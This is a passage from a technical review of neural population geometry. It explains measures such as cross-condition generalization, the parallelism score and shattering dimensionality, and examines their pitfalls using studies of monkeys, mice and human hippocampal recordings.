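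Correlated noise can have a similar effect. If the noise on the first two axes has a correlation of 0.5 in the square arrangement of the worked example (a = b = 1, g = 0, s = 0.5), the best decoder for rewarded trials has weights proportional to (1, −0.5). The negative weight on the second axis cancels some of the shared noise, and the decoder is right on 99% of new rewarded trials. On unrewarded trials, the second coordinate falls from 1 to −1, which raises every score by 1 and puts the average for context 2 exactly on the boundary. The decoder gets half of the unrewarded context 2 trials wrong, so its accuracy drops to 0.75 although the PS is still 1.

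*Data Distributional Properties As Inductive Bias for Systematic Generalization* (2025) found a fairly strong correlation in trained networks, averaging 0.73, between a parallelism score and accuracy on data outside the training distribution. That leaves nearly half of the variance in accuracy unexplained.

### How the choice of splits changes the result

In the four-point example, there are four ways to train a context decoder on one condition from each context. Two of these splits are matched by reward. The decoder trains on rewarded trials and is tested on unrewarded ones, or the reverse. The previous section used only these two splits. The other two train on a rewarded condition from one context and an unrewarded condition from the other. These are matched by image, since each of the two images is rewarded in only one context.

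Each kind of split confounds context with another variable. Among rewarded trials that variable is the image, which is why the decoder also uses the third axis. Among trials with a single image, context 1 always comes with one reward value and context 2 with the other, so the decoder also uses the second axis, which encodes reward. By the same reasoning as before, its accuracy on the other image is

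$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{a^2-b^2}{s\sqrt{a^2+b^2}}\right)$$

and the cosine between the two directions is (a² − b²)/(a² + b²). With a = b, the accuracy is 0.5 and the cosine is 0, whatever g is. With a = b = 1 and s = 0.5 as before, the results are:

| g | Cosine, pairs matched by reward | Cosine, pairs matched by image | PS | Accuracy, splits matched by reward | Accuracy, all four splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
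| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | −0.38 | 0 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.29 |

The PS is 0 in both of the last two rows, although the decoder performs at chance in one and is nearly always wrong in the other. Taking the maximum hides the reversal because the image pairing's cosine of 0 is higher than −0.38. A researcher who suspects a reversal should also look at the cosines of the individual pairings.

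Averaging over all four splits has a different drawback. It lowers the accuracy for a perfect square from 0.98 to 0.74. If reward is encoded twice as strongly as context (b = 2), the decoder's accuracy on the image-matched splits falls to 0.004, and the overall average is 0.49. Context then seems to be at chance even though the geometry is a perfect rectangle, in which context varies along its own axis and generalizes well across reward. A CCGP value is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper lists the splits that were averaged.

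Training on more conditions largely solves this problem. Suppose the eight conditions of the button task form a box, with context, reward and action along its three sides. The four conditions of each context are then the corners of one face, and leaving one out of each context turns both faces into triangles. Seen along the context direction, the triangles overlap or share an edge whichever corners are missing, so their closest points are directly opposite each other. Bernardi and colleagues used maximum-margin decoders, which place the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training points. If trained on the condition averages, such a decoder would use exactly the context direction in all 16 splits, however strong reward and action are. Noisy training trials may tilt the decoder's direction somewhat.

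The result depends much more on the choice of training conditions when there are only one or two per side. Bernardi and colleagues trained on three per side for their main results and note that larger training sets typically give better generalization. Decodanda has a setting that limits how many variables may differ between the two left-out conditions. The default of one keeps only the matched splits.

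### What counts as chance

Bernardi and colleagues use two null models to estimate the CCGP we would expect from activity with no abstract format. These models are artificial data sets that lack some of the structure of the real one.

One null model randomly shuffles the condition labels across trials, separately for each neuron, keeping the number of trials per condition the same. This preserves each neuron's overall distribution of firing rates but destroys almost all other structure. Running the full analysis on many shuffled data sets gives the range of scores to expect if the activity carried no information about the conditions. If the real score is outside this range, a lack of such information is unlikely to explain it.

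But activity can carry a lot of information without having an abstract format, as in the random arrangement. CCGP averages 0.5 across random arrangements, but any one of them can score well by chance. In N dimensions, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of 1/√N, which is 0.32 for ten dimensions. In the four-point example, a reward-matched cosine of 0.3 gives an accuracy of 0.77. Shuffled data don't show how often such high scores occur by chance, because with many trials all the shuffled conditions have nearly the same average activity and the scores stay close to 0.5.

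The other null model therefore keeps the conditions distinct and randomizes only where they lie. It draws a random location for each condition's average and rescales these locations so that the total variance between conditions matches the real data. It then moves each condition's cloud of trials to its new location and permutes the neuron labels within the cloud, differently for each condition. The clouds keep their shapes but no longer line up with each other. A decoder can typically still separate the conditions in such data, but any generalization to left-out conditions is accidental. This is the right comparison for abstraction because it tests whether the conditions are arranged more regularly than they would be by chance. Bernardi and colleagues calculated the chance range under both null models for each measure and used the wider one, which came from the random geometry for CCGP and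 from the label shuffle for held-out accuracy and the PS.

Bernardi and colleagues advise against comparing context with the other 34 dichotomies, because the dichotomies describe the same eight points and their labels partly overlap, so their scores are correlated. Testing all 35 also produces false positives. If the chance range covers two standard deviations on each side, one or two of the 35 would typically fall outside it even in a random arrangement. The team had registered its interest in context, reward and action in advance, which makes positive results for these three more credible than a high score for an unnamed dichotomy.

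Another null model tests for the opposite case, in which the conditions are arranged less regularly than a perfect box. Bernardi and colleagues built artificial boxes, tuned their sides to reproduce the measured CCGP of the three named variables, and compared their SD with that of the recordings. A higher SD in the recordings means that neurons also mix the variables nonlinearly.

### Neurons recorded at different times

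Bernardi and colleagues combined the responses of separately recorded neurons into what they call "pseudo-simultaneous" population vectors. They pooled neurons from both monkeys, so the vectors describe a population that no single brain contains. They made 10,000 vectors per condition from as few as ten real trials per neuron, but making more vectors from the same trials adds no information about the neurons' average responses.

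This method discards noise correlations, the tendency of neurons to fluctuate together from trial to trial within a condition. Losing them can make decoding look better or worse than it is. Suppose two neurons have average firing rates one standard deviation above a midpoint in context 1 and one standard deviation below it in context 2. If their noise is independent, as in pseudo-simultaneous data, the best linear decoder has an accuracy of 0.92. If the real noise has a correlation of 0.5, the true accuracy is 0.88, because the shared fluctuations look like changes of context. If one of the neurons instead fires more in context 2 and the correlation is still 0.5, the decoder subtracts one rate from the other, which cancels most of the shared noise, and the true accuracy is 0.98.

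CCGP can be more sensitive than ordinary accuracy to missing noise correlations. In the square with correlated noise, suppose the two axes are neurons recorded separately. Pseudo-simultaneous data would lack the correlation, and the measured accuracy on unrewarded trials would be 0.98 instead of the true 0.75. Accuracy on rewarded trials would hardly change.

Simultaneous recordings show how much noise correlations affect decoding in practice. In *Adaptation shapes the representational geometry in mouse V1*, Dipoppa, Nogueira and colleagues (2025) recorded hundreds of neurons simultaneously in the mouse visual cortex and trained decoders to distinguish gratings of different orientations. When they removed the noise correlations by shuffling each neuron's trials within a stimulus, accuracy rose only modestly. Orientation decoders trained on trials when the mouse was running and tested on trials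 when it was still, or the reverse, did about as well as decoders trained and tested in the same state. So high cross-condition generalization isn't merely a product of pseudo-simultaneous data, although the distortion from such data could be larger in other brain areas and tasks.

### Cross-classification in brain imaging

Brain-imaging researchers were testing decoders across conditions before CCGP had a name. *Multivariate cross-classification* (Kaplan, Man and Greening, 2015) reviews studies that trained a classifier in one setting, such as seeing objects, and tested it in another, such as touching them. In one of these, Dinstein and colleagues scanned people while they made or watched the hand gestures of rock, paper, scissors. Activity in part of the parietal cortex distinguished the gestures in both conditions, but a classifier trained on one condition failed on the other. A later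 study by Oosterhof and colleagues found cross-classification of actions in this region, possibly because it selected voxels along the folded surface of the cortex. A failure to generalize may therefore come from the choice of voxels, since the voxels that work best for classification within one sense aren't necessarily the ones that work across senses.

Unlike CCGP, cross-classification usually tests one chosen variable across one chosen change. As *Resolving the neural dynamics of visual and auditory scene processing* puts it, success shows that the representation tolerates whatever differs between the training and test sets. It does not show anything else. Kaplan and colleagues recommend comparing the score with accuracy within each setting, which acts as a soft ceiling. A cross-classification accuracy of 0.60 is impressive if the classifier reaches only 0.62 within a setting, but much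 less so if it reaches 0.95.

They also recommend reporting both directions, because the results can differ. In another study by Oosterhof and colleagues, a classifier trained on imagined actions worked on performed ones, but one trained on performed actions did not work on imagined ones. Averaging the two directions would have hidden this difference. One possible reason for it is that imagining an action engages only some of the voxels involved in performing it, so a classifier trained on performed actions could rely on voxels that carry no signal during imagery.

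Cross-classification can succeed without decoding what the researchers intended. If one object attracts more attention than another both when seen and when heard, a classifier can tell them apart by attention alone, without using the object's identity. *Reasoning with programs in replay* reduces a related risk by randomization. Participants learned that certain objects stood for operations such as "swap" or "branch" on a figure's hat, limbs or shape. The researchers trained classifiers to distinguish the operations on two of these attributes and tested them on the third. They randomly assigned objects to operations for each participant, so the objects' appearance could not explain successful generalization across objects. This randomization doesn't remove confounds that belong to the operations themselves, so if "branch" were harder than "swap", a classifier could still distinguish them by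 effort.

### Generalization across time

Time can also be the condition that changes. *Characterizing the dynamics of mental representations* (King and Dehaene, 2014) describes a method in which a researcher trains a separate decoder at each moment of a trial and tests it at all moments. The scores form a matrix, with training time on one axis, testing time on the other, and ordinary decoding accuracy along the diagonal. Scores are high across the whole matrix if one activity pattern lasts throughout the trial, but only near the diagonal if the information passes through a series of different patterns. The diagonal alone may not distinguish these cases. For example, decoders could tell unexpected sounds from repeated ones using brain recordings from about 100 to 400 milliseconds after the sound, but each decoder worked only briefly within that period.

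Some decoders score below chance when tested at times other than the one they were trained on. King and Dehaene cite an experiment in which a decoder trained at an image's onset to identify its position gave reversed answers after the image disappeared. They leave open why such reversals happen. For such tests they prefer AUROC to accuracy, because a decoder may assign every trial at a new time to the same class, as in the parallelogram.

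Spaak, Watanabe and colleagues (2017), in *Stable and Dynamic Coding for Working Memory in Primate Prefrontal Cortex*, applied the same idea to monkeys that had to remember where a spot had appeared and later look there. They correlated the differences between locations' activity patterns at one moment with those at another, instead of training decoders. This is much like testing a simple linear classifier. The patterns changed quickly while the spot was visible and shortly afterwards, then generalized well across the rest of the delay. In the experiment with eight locations, the distances between the locations' activity patterns were much the same during the cue and the delay, with a correlation of 0.91.

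The locations thus kept their arrangement relative to each other while the neurons that encoded them changed. A decoder trained during the cue would work poorly during the delay, but one trained during the delay could read out the location. For the same reason, a variable could have a high CCGP at each moment and still need a new decoder from one moment to the next.

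## Recordings from trained monkeys and people

Bernardi and colleagues began recording only after their monkeys had mastered the button task and their performance was stable. This makes conditions easy to compare, because each one occurs many times while the animal's behavior stays much the same. But recordings made after training can't show how the geometry arose. They also can't show directly whether the animal needs that geometry, though comparing correct trials with errors gives some indirect evidence.

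### Decoding a variable to which no neuron is selective

In an experiment on working memory, two monkeys remembered two objects and their order. After a delay, they took one of two tests. In the recognition test, they judged whether a new sequence matched the original. In the recall test, they saw three objects on a screen and looked at the two they remembered in the right order. The first object was one of four and the second was one of the remaining three, so the two tests gave 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 conditions. The researchers analyzed 237 neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex.

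A linear decoder's peak accuracy was nearly 100% for the first object, the second object and the type of test. The researchers then removed every neuron's selectivity for one of these variables. For the type of test, they added noise that made each neuron's average response over the 12 recall conditions equal to its average over the 12 recognition conditions, but kept the differences between individual conditions. This reduced the decoder's accuracy for the type of test to chance early in the trial. But accuracy rose back toward its original level as the monkey saw more objects, and it was higher when the decoder used more neurons.

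A linear decoder can get most of the 24 conditions right even if no neuron's average differs between the two tests. It can't get all of them right, because no weighted sum of the neurons has an average that differs either. For example, a score of +1 in eleven recall conditions and −11 in the twelfth averages zero but is on the correct side in eleven of the twelve. Such a score requires neurons that respond to particular combinations of objects and test, and these combinations have to differ from neuron to neuron.

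The researchers also estimated the dimensionality of the activity by counting how many classifications of the conditions a linear decoder could perform. In the delay after the second object, the estimate came close to its maximum of 24. For simulated neurons with pure selectivity and the same noise, it stayed below 8. This agrees with the theory, which allows such neurons at most 8 dimensions: three for each of the two objects, one for the type of test and one for the offset. Eight dimensions guarantee only 256 classifications, while 24 allow about 17 million.

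The estimate grows with the number of neurons, and beyond 237 it relies on artificial ones. The researchers made these by swapping the objects' labels in real recordings, so a neuron that preferred object A could also serve as one that preferred object B. They checked that this didn't add spurious dimensions, but they still had to assume that the neurons they didn't record resemble the ones they did.

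High dimensionality by itself doesn't show whether decoders generalize to new conditions, which Bernardi and colleagues tested with the button task.

### The button task in three brain areas

The monkeys' behavior suggests that they knew the rules for all four images changed together. Just after an unsignalled switch, they usually responded incorrectly to the first image. Once they had seen at least one image under the new rules, they performed above chance on images they had not seen since the switch, and soon settled at about 90% correct. Bernardi and colleagues point out that this doesn't prove that the monkeys had a concept of context, because a large look-up table of trial sequences could produce the same behavior.

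The team recorded 1,378 neurons: 629 in the hippocampus, 335 in the anterior cingulate cortex and 414 in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. For the main analyses, they used only correct trials that followed another correct trial and came at least five trials after a switch.

They first looked at the 900 milliseconds that ended just before the brain areas could respond to the new image, so the eight conditions in this analysis are those of the previous trial. A decoder could read most of the 35 dichotomies, and the shattering dimensionality was 0.70 in the hippocampus, 0.74 in the cingulate and 0.75 in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. Very few dichotomies had a CCGP above chance. Context and the previous reward had one in all three areas. The previous action had one only in the two prefrontal areas, although an ordinary decoder could also read it in the hippocampus.

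In the 900 milliseconds after the brain began to respond to the image, SD rose to 0.88 or 0.89 in all three areas, and CCGP was now high for reward and action. In the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, however, CCGP for context fell to chance, although ordinary decoding accuracy was about 0.9. Context was at most weakly abstract in the cingulate, and the hippocampus preserved its abstract format better. So in a single brain area, a context decoder could generalize at one moment and fail to do so less than a second later. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because the earlier decoder had to generalize across the conditions of the previous trial and the later one across those of the current trial.

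Context loses its abstract format just when the monkey needs it, possibly because the correct action is an exclusive-or of image and context. Some neurons therefore have to mix the two nonlinearly, which tends to lower CCGP. Bernardi and colleagues suggest this explanation but say they would need more neurons to test it.

Suppose the average activity in each condition were the sum of an image part and a context part. The decoder trains on three of the four images in each context, so at least two images appear in both contexts, and for those images the two contexts differ only in the context part. A maximum-margin decoder trained on the exact averages would then use only the context direction, and its CCGP would be high if there were little noise. A CCGP at chance therefore suggests that the effect of context depended on the image.

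Noise weakens this argument, though. Bernardi and colleagues trained their CCGP decoders on averages of as few as ten trials per condition. When the averages are noisy, the decoder relies partly on differences between the images that appear in only one context during training. Those differences push it toward the wrong context in the left-out conditions, so strong responses to images could lower CCGP even if the effects of image and context simply added.

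### What changes when the animal makes a mistake

If an animal relies on a certain geometry, that geometry should deteriorate when the animal gets a trial wrong. In the object-memory experiment, the researchers could test this only for recall, where 121 neurons had enough error trials. Dimensionality was close to its maximum of 12 on correct trials and significantly lower on error trials. The monkeys had apparently not forgotten the objects, since decoders trained on correct trials identified both objects just as well on error trials. The difference in dimensionality disappeared when the researchers subtracted the nonlinear part of each neuron's response, but remained when they subtracted the linear part. So the nonlinear mixing of the variables deteriorated on error trials, even though the neurons still encoded the variables.

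Bernardi and colleagues made a similar argument for context, using the period before the image appeared. They matched the number of neurons across areas, at 180 each, and compared how much each measure fell on error trials:

| Area | Fall in CCGP (± 1 SD) | Fall in ordinary accuracy (± 1 SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Hippocampus | 0.107 ± 0.038 | 0.069 ± 0.108 |
| Dorsolateral prefrontal | 0.069 ± 0.030 | 0.063 ± 0.090 |
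| Anterior cingulate | 0.065 ± 0.031 | 0.053 ± 0.098 |

The fall in CCGP was statistically significant in every area, but the fall in ordinary accuracy was not significant in any. The researchers conclude that behavior is related to the geometry of context, not to whether context is decodable.

The table supports only the first half of that conclusion. In the two prefrontal areas, ordinary accuracy fell by nearly as much as CCGP, but its uncertainty was about three times as wide. To show that the two measures behave differently, we would have to test the difference between the two falls, which is 0.038 in the hippocampus, 0.006 in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and 0.012 in the cingulate. Both measures come from the same neurons, so their errors may be correlated. Even if the correlation were perfect, which would make the test most sensitive, the difference would be only about half a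 standard deviation in the hippocampus and less than a fifth in the other two areas. The data are therefore compatible with equal falls. The CCGP result is also somewhat fragile in the cingulate, where its p-value of about 0.019 would rise above 0.05 after a standard correction for testing three areas.

Noisier activity on error trials could produce the same numbers without any change in geometry. In the worked example from the theory section, with a = b = 1 and g = 0.5, raising the noise from s = 0.5 to s = 0.7 lowers ordinary accuracy for context from 0.977 to 0.923 and accuracy on the left-out reward value from 0.910 to 0.831. These falls of about 0.05 and 0.08 are close to those in the table. The generalizing decoder loses more because its test conditions were already closer to its boundary.

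Noise is a less convincing explanation for the object-memory result. It would lower the estimated dimensionality, but it should also have made the objects harder to decode. The researchers also ruled out changes in the variability of single neurons and in average firing rates. However, the disrupted mixing may not have caused the monkey's error, because a lapse of attention could have caused both.

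*A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* (Kira, Safaai and colleagues, 2023) provides a third comparison, in mice. A mouse in a virtual maze first ran past black or white walls. After a short delay, it saw one black and one white wall and had to turn toward the color it remembered. The correct turn was the exclusive-or of the remembered color and the current arrangement of the walls. After two to four months of training, the mice chose correctly about 90% of the time. Some neurons responded to combinations of the remembered and current cues, and their joint activity was more informative before correct choices than before errors.

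This result and the object-memory result both link errors to weaker nonlinear mixing, whereas the button-task result links them to weaker generalization. These findings are compatible because the maze requires an exclusive-or when the researchers measured the activity, while the button-task measurement was taken before the image appeared, when the monkey only has to keep track of context.

### A decoder that reverses in the human hippocampus

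Recordings from single human neurons come mostly from epilepsy patients, in whom surgeons place electrodes to find the source of seizures. In *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position*, Chericoni, Diao and colleagues (2026) recorded 726 hippocampal neurons in 21 such patients playing a video game. The patient steered a circle with a joystick and had up to 20 seconds to catch a fleeing square, the prey. Many trials had two prey, and the patient could choose which to chase.

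About 30% of the neurons tracked the position of the patient's own circle, 26% tracked the chosen prey's position, and 19% tracked the other prey's. These groups overlapped, and there was no sign of separate populations for the different agents. But the population's activity varied along mostly different directions for different agents. The ten directions that captured 71% of the variation in activity with the patient's own position captured only 12% of the variation with the chosen prey's position.

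The researchers then trained a linear decoder to tell whether one agent was on the left or the right of the screen and tested it on activity related to another agent. For a few patients whose eye movements they had recorded, they also trained a decoder on the position of the patient's gaze. Its accuracies are in the last row:

| Decoder trained on | Tested on own circle | Tested on chosen prey | Tested on unchosen prey |
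|---|---|---|---|
| Own circle | – | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| Chosen prey | – | – | 0.26 |
| Gaze | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.44 |

All of these differ significantly from chance except the 0.44. A decoder trained on the patient's own position worked fairly well for the chosen prey but was wrong about two times in three for the unchosen prey. Activity that meant "left" for the patient tended to mean "right" for the unchosen prey. This is a milder version of arrangement C in the first section.

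Chericoni and colleagues count the reversed scores as generalization too. This is reasonable for a study of how the brain organizes information, because a reversed decoder is still informative. Bernardi and colleagues are stricter and require above-chance accuracy in the new conditions. Averaging the two transfers from the patient's own position would hide the reversal, because the average, 0.525, is close to chance.

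A decoder can fail to transfer even when two codes have a very regular relationship. A linear transformation of the activity pattern for the chosen prey predicted the pattern for the unchosen prey well, explaining 85% of the variance in cross-validation. Yet a decoder trained on one prey and applied unchanged to the other had an accuracy of only 0.26. A transformation can rotate or flip the decoder's direction, and an unchanged decoder doesn't correct for this, although a researcher who knows the transformation can.

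The test also differs from CCGP in the button task, where the decoded variable stays the same and the other variables change. Here the decoded variable changes too, from one agent's position to another's, so the game itself could produce the pattern. Patients steer toward the prey they are chasing, so the circle and that prey will often be on the same side of the screen, and patients typically looked at one or the other. The researchers estimated a separate response map for each agent, using a regression designed to handle such correlations. It is hard to judge how completely the regression removed them, because patients could look and move freely. An experiment that placed the agents independently of each other would settle whether the game produces the pattern.

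### Largely separate neurons for content and context

The results so far are consistent with the same neurons carrying many variables at once. Recordings from the human medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus, complicate this. In *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context*, Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2026) recorded 3,109 neurons in 16 patients. Each trial began with one of five questions, such as "Bigger?" or "Like better?", which served as the context. The patient then saw two pictures and had to compare them to answer the question.

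Of these neurons, 597 responded differently to different pictures, 200 responded differently depending on the question, and only 73 did both. Only 50 responded to particular combinations of picture and question, though about three would be expected by chance. The researchers think this largely separate coding favors flexible generalization, since a patient can recall the same item in different contexts and the same context with different items.

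The picture and question populations are largely separate because few neurons are selective for the question, and there is no sign that the brain actively keeps the two apart. If the two kinds of selectivity were distributed independently across neurons, about 38 neurons would show both (597 × 200 / 3,109). Nearly twice as many did, so a neuron selective for pictures was more likely than others to be selective for the question as well. The team had chosen the pictures in advance because they evoked selective responses, which increases the number of picture neurons.

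The context code generalized well across pictures. A decoder trained and tested on the same pictures identified the question with an accuracy of 0.866, and one tested on pictures left out of its training reached 0.764. Chance was 0.2. Picture decoders had an accuracy of 0.995 whether they were tested with the same question as in training or a new one. These figures come from neurons pooled across patients. Within single recording sessions, accuracy for the question averaged only about 0.23 to 0.30, depending on the question. The pooled context decoder also used only neurons that had passed a test for an effect of the question, averaged over all pictures. This test favors neurons that respond to the question in the same way for every picture, so generalization across pictures may be weaker in the whole population.

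The small number of combination neurons does not necessarily mean that the population has low dimensionality. Bausch and colleagues counted a neuron only if its effect was significant at the 0.001 level, and many weak interactions could miss this threshold but still add dimensions together. Bernardi and colleagues make the same point about monkeys, where the linear part of a single neuron's response usually dominates, so the nonlinear part is easy to miss one neuron at a time. But Bausch and colleagues also measured the average size of each effect over all neurons, significant or not. On their scale, the interaction averaged 0.036, barely above the 0.034 in shuffled data, compared with 0.059 for the question and 0.114 for the picture. Nonlinear mixing was therefore present but weak. In the worked example, weak mixing reduces generalization only slightly, which fits the good transfer across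 pictures.

Just before these patients chose, decoders also identified both the question and the pictures better when the choice was going to be objectively correct. The evidence is modest, with one-sided p-values of 0.013 for the question and 0.035 for the pictures, but it counts against a general rule that errors affect only the geometry and not ordinary decoding. The monkey data could not establish that rule either.

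The studies differ in too many other ways to attribute the contrast with the monkeys to species. The patients read the context from the screen and followed instructions, while the monkeys were trained extensively and had to infer the context from their mistakes. The strongest evidence of nonlinear mixing in monkeys also comes from the prefrontal cortex, where Bausch and colleagues didn't record.

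### How coding varies across the mouse cortex

Brain areas are easier to compare when they are recorded during the same task and analyzed in the same way. In *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, Posani, Wang and colleagues (2024) analyzed nearly 14,000 neurons from 43 regions of the mouse cortex. The recordings come from the International Brain Laboratory, a consortium whose members trained mice on the same task. A mouse sees an image on one side of a screen and turns a wheel to bring it to the center. In some blocks of trials the image appears on the left 80% of the time, and in others it appears on the right 80% of the time, so the mouse can learn which side to expect.

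The researchers described each neuron by how strongly it responded to eight variables, including the side of the image, the type of block, the mouse's choice and the movement of its whiskers. To test whether the neurons within a region fell into distinct groups, such as "choice neurons" and "whisker neurons", they ran a clustering algorithm on the real neurons and on artificial ones drawn from a smooth distribution with the same averages and correlations. The real neurons formed clearer groups than the artificial ones only in primary sensory areas, such as those that first receive signals from the eyes or whiskers. In other regions, the neurons' responses varied too continuously to sort into types.

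Groups did appear when the researchers pooled neurons from several regions, because neurons in different regions respond, on average, to different things. A study that combines regions could therefore find groups that don't exist within any one of them.

Dimensionality, measured as the number of directions that account for most of the variation between conditions, showed the opposite pattern. It was lower in sensory regions and higher in those associated with cognition. The researchers also showed mathematically that strong grouping limits dimensionality, since near-copies of a neuron add hardly any new directions.

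Outside experts disagree about how general such findings are, and researchers have long disagreed about whether neurons form functional categories. In The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories*, Anne Churchland, who helped produce the recordings, finds the result plausible because a brain with less structure needs less precise wiring. The senior author, Stefano Fusi, acknowledges that neurons might behave differently in more emotional, realistic situations. His team is now testing whether the result holds in people, according to the Zuckerman Institute's *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades*, which announced the study's publication in *Nature* in 2026. Human data would allow a more direct comparison with Bausch and colleagues, since the mouse analysis covered the cortex but not the hippocampus.

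Shattering dimensionality hardly changed from region to region, although grouping and the number of main directions did. It was above 90% of its maximum in every region, including the sensory areas where neurons formed groups, so a linear decoder could learn nearly any division of this task's conditions almost anywhere in the mouse cortex.

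## Recordings compared across learning and across individuals

Recordings made after training don't show whether behavior depends on the geometry they reveal. If it does, the geometry should appear when an individual learns the behavior, and it should differ between individuals who solve the same task differently. These predictions could turn out to be wrong, so checking them is a stronger test than a single recording made after training. Even if they hold, something else, such as attention, could be changing both the geometry and the behavior.

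### Patients who did and did not infer the hidden context

*A Study on the Content, Format, and Implementation of Neural Representations* (Courellis, 2025) describes an experiment in which 17 epilepsy patients did a task much like the monkeys' button task. On each trial, a patient saw one of four images, such as a car or a piece of fruit, and pressed left or right. A correct answer earned 5 or 25 cents. Every 15 to 32 trials, the hidden context switched without warning and the correct button changed for all four images. The patients had never done the task before, and each session used new images.

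A patient who understands this structure needs only one mistake after a switch to work out the new answers for the other three images. A patient who doesn't has to relearn each image separately, but can still be accurate by the end of the block. The researchers dropped six of the 42 sessions because the patient was at chance even on images already seen since the last switch. They sorted the other 36 by accuracy on the first image after the initial mistake that the patient had not yet seen since the switch. This accuracy was significantly above chance in 22 sessions ("inference present") and not in the other 14 ("inference absent").

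This rule is strict because each session had only 9 to 15 switches. A patient had to get about 8 out of 9 or 12 out of 15 right, so someone who inferred the answer three times in four would fail more than half the time. Some "absent" sessions may therefore contain partial inference, which would make a real difference between the groups harder to detect.

The recordings covered 2,694 neurons in six brain areas, including 494 in the hippocampus. After the image appeared, decoders could read context from the hippocampus only in inference-present sessions. The CCGP for context was above chance in these sessions (p = 0.02) but not in the others (p = 0.51), and the parallelism score showed the same contrast more strongly. The grouping of images that share a correct button also became abstract. Other areas had abstract formats for some variables, such as the button press in the pre-supplementary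 motor area, but not for context at this point in the trial. In Bernardi and colleagues' trained monkeys, context was abstract in prefrontal areas too, at least before the image appeared. Courellis and colleagues suggest that context may start in the hippocampus and spread to the cortex with long training.

These results alone don't show that the format of context changed, because a decoder can't generalize a variable that it can't read out. The researchers also trained a context decoder on trials with one image and tested it on trials with another. Ordinary accuracy for context within single images was similar in the two groups of sessions (0.63 without inference and 0.67 with it), but generalization to the other image was at chance without inference and significantly better with it. Decoders trained to distinguish two images also generalized better to the other context when patients inferred,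 although their ordinary accuracy was again similar (0.73 and 0.76).

The evidence for this change of format is moderate. The p-values for generalization range from 0.012 to 0.041, and they come from tests that treat the six pairs of the same four images as independent. Ordinary accuracy for context also rose slightly (p = 0.065), which may account for part of the better generalization.

Single-neuron recordings suggest how the directions became more parallel. For each image-selective neuron in the hippocampus, the researchers checked whether a change of context moved its firing rate in the same direction for all four images. Scores ranged from 0 (up for two images and down for two) to 4 (the same direction for all four, as expected from a linear mixed neuron). The average score was 1.8 without inference and 2.9 with it, compared with 1.5 expected if the directions were random.

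On error trials in inference-present sessions, decoders could not identify the context, even from the second before the image appeared. Courellis concludes that the representation is related to behavior from trial to trial. But the two contexts have opposite correct answers, so a patient who has the wrong context in mind will press the wrong button for every image. A decoder scored against the true context would then be marked wrong too, even if the geometry were intact. A mixture of these errors and simple lapses could bring the decoder's accuracy down to chance.

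### The effect of verbal instruction

After the first session, the experimenter told every patient that some images share a correct response and usually change together. A second session with new images began after a break of about four minutes. Of the 12 patients the researchers could classify, five began to infer only in the second session, four never did, and three had inferred from the start.

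In the five participants who began to infer, context became decodable from the hippocampus and its CCGP rose just above chance (p = 0.047). The share of hippocampal neurons that responded to context grew from 6 of 75 to 17 of 93. The four who never inferred did well on images they had already seen since the switch, but context was not decodable in either session. They had heard the same instructions, so hearing about the structure was not enough to produce the geometry.

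The three patients who needed no help provide weaker evidence. Their parallelism score for context was above chance in both sessions, but their CCGP was not above chance in either (p = 0.21 and 0.31). Courellis attributes the CCGP result to the small number of neurons, which hurts a decoder tested on single trials more than a score calculated from averages. This is plausible, but it leaves open whether a decoder for context would have generalized in these patients.

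The Zuckerman Institute's *Scientists Capture Clearest Glimpse of How Brain Cells Embody Thought*, which announced the study's publication in *Nature* in August 2024, reports that some volunteers learned the rules only through verbal instruction and formed the same structured representations. This overstates the role of the instructions, which described how the images were related. Volunteers still had to learn the correct button for each new image by trial and error, and the second session gave them more practice. No group repeated the task without instructions, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the instructions from that of practice.

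### Monkeys learning a rule from scratch

Patients who infer may differ from those who don't in many other ways. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* avoids this problem by following the same two monkeys for about five weeks, starting with their first session on the task. The monkeys only had to keep looking at the center of a screen while a color and then a shape appeared. Only blue followed by a square, or green followed by a diamond, led to a reward, so reward was an exclusive-or of color and shape. As the monkeys learned, they more often looked away early when a trial would bring no reward.

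In a second experiment, the researchers added two new colors, pink and khaki. One of them followed the same shape rule as blue and the other the same rule as green, so each color signalled one of two contexts. The researchers divided each experiment into four learning stages and compared the first with the last:

| Experiment | Variable | Ordinary decoding | Generalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Color | Fell | – |
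| 1 | Shape | Fell | – |
| 1 | Width of the shape (irrelevant to reward) | Fell | – |
| 1 | Exclusive-or of color and shape | No clear change | Rose |
| 2 | Old or new pair of colors | Fell | – |
| 2 | Context | No clear change | Rose |
| 2 | Shape | No clear change | Rose |
| 2 | Exclusive-or of context and shape | No clear change | High from the start |

Shattering dimensionality fell in both experiments. In the first, the share of the variation between conditions that lay along a single direction grew from 47% to 58%. Consistent with this, single neurons' preferences for color, shape and the exclusive-or looked randomly mixed at first but had shifted toward the exclusive-or by the last stage.

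The better generalization in the first experiment could come from a reward signal. When the monkey expects juice, the prefrontal cortex may receive the same signal whichever color and shape predicted it, and a decoder could rely on that. The second experiment rules this out for context, because the researchers measured context while only the color was visible and the monkey couldn't yet know whether a reward would come. They trained a decoder to tell blue from green and tested it on pink and khaki, and vice versa. It was only slightly above chance in the first stage, but by the last stage it did about as well as an ordinary context decoder. The correlation between neurons' context preferences for the two color pairs rose from −0.15 to 0.37. Ordinary decoding of context hardly changed, so these results are clearer evidence of a change in format than the hippocampal result in patients.

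The monkeys distinguished rewarded from unrewarded trials better in their first three sessions with the new colors than in their first three sessions with the original ones. But the context code took weeks to line up across the color pairs, so it is unlikely to explain this early advantage. The exclusive-or code generalized immediately and is a more likely explanation, although it may again reflect expected reward.

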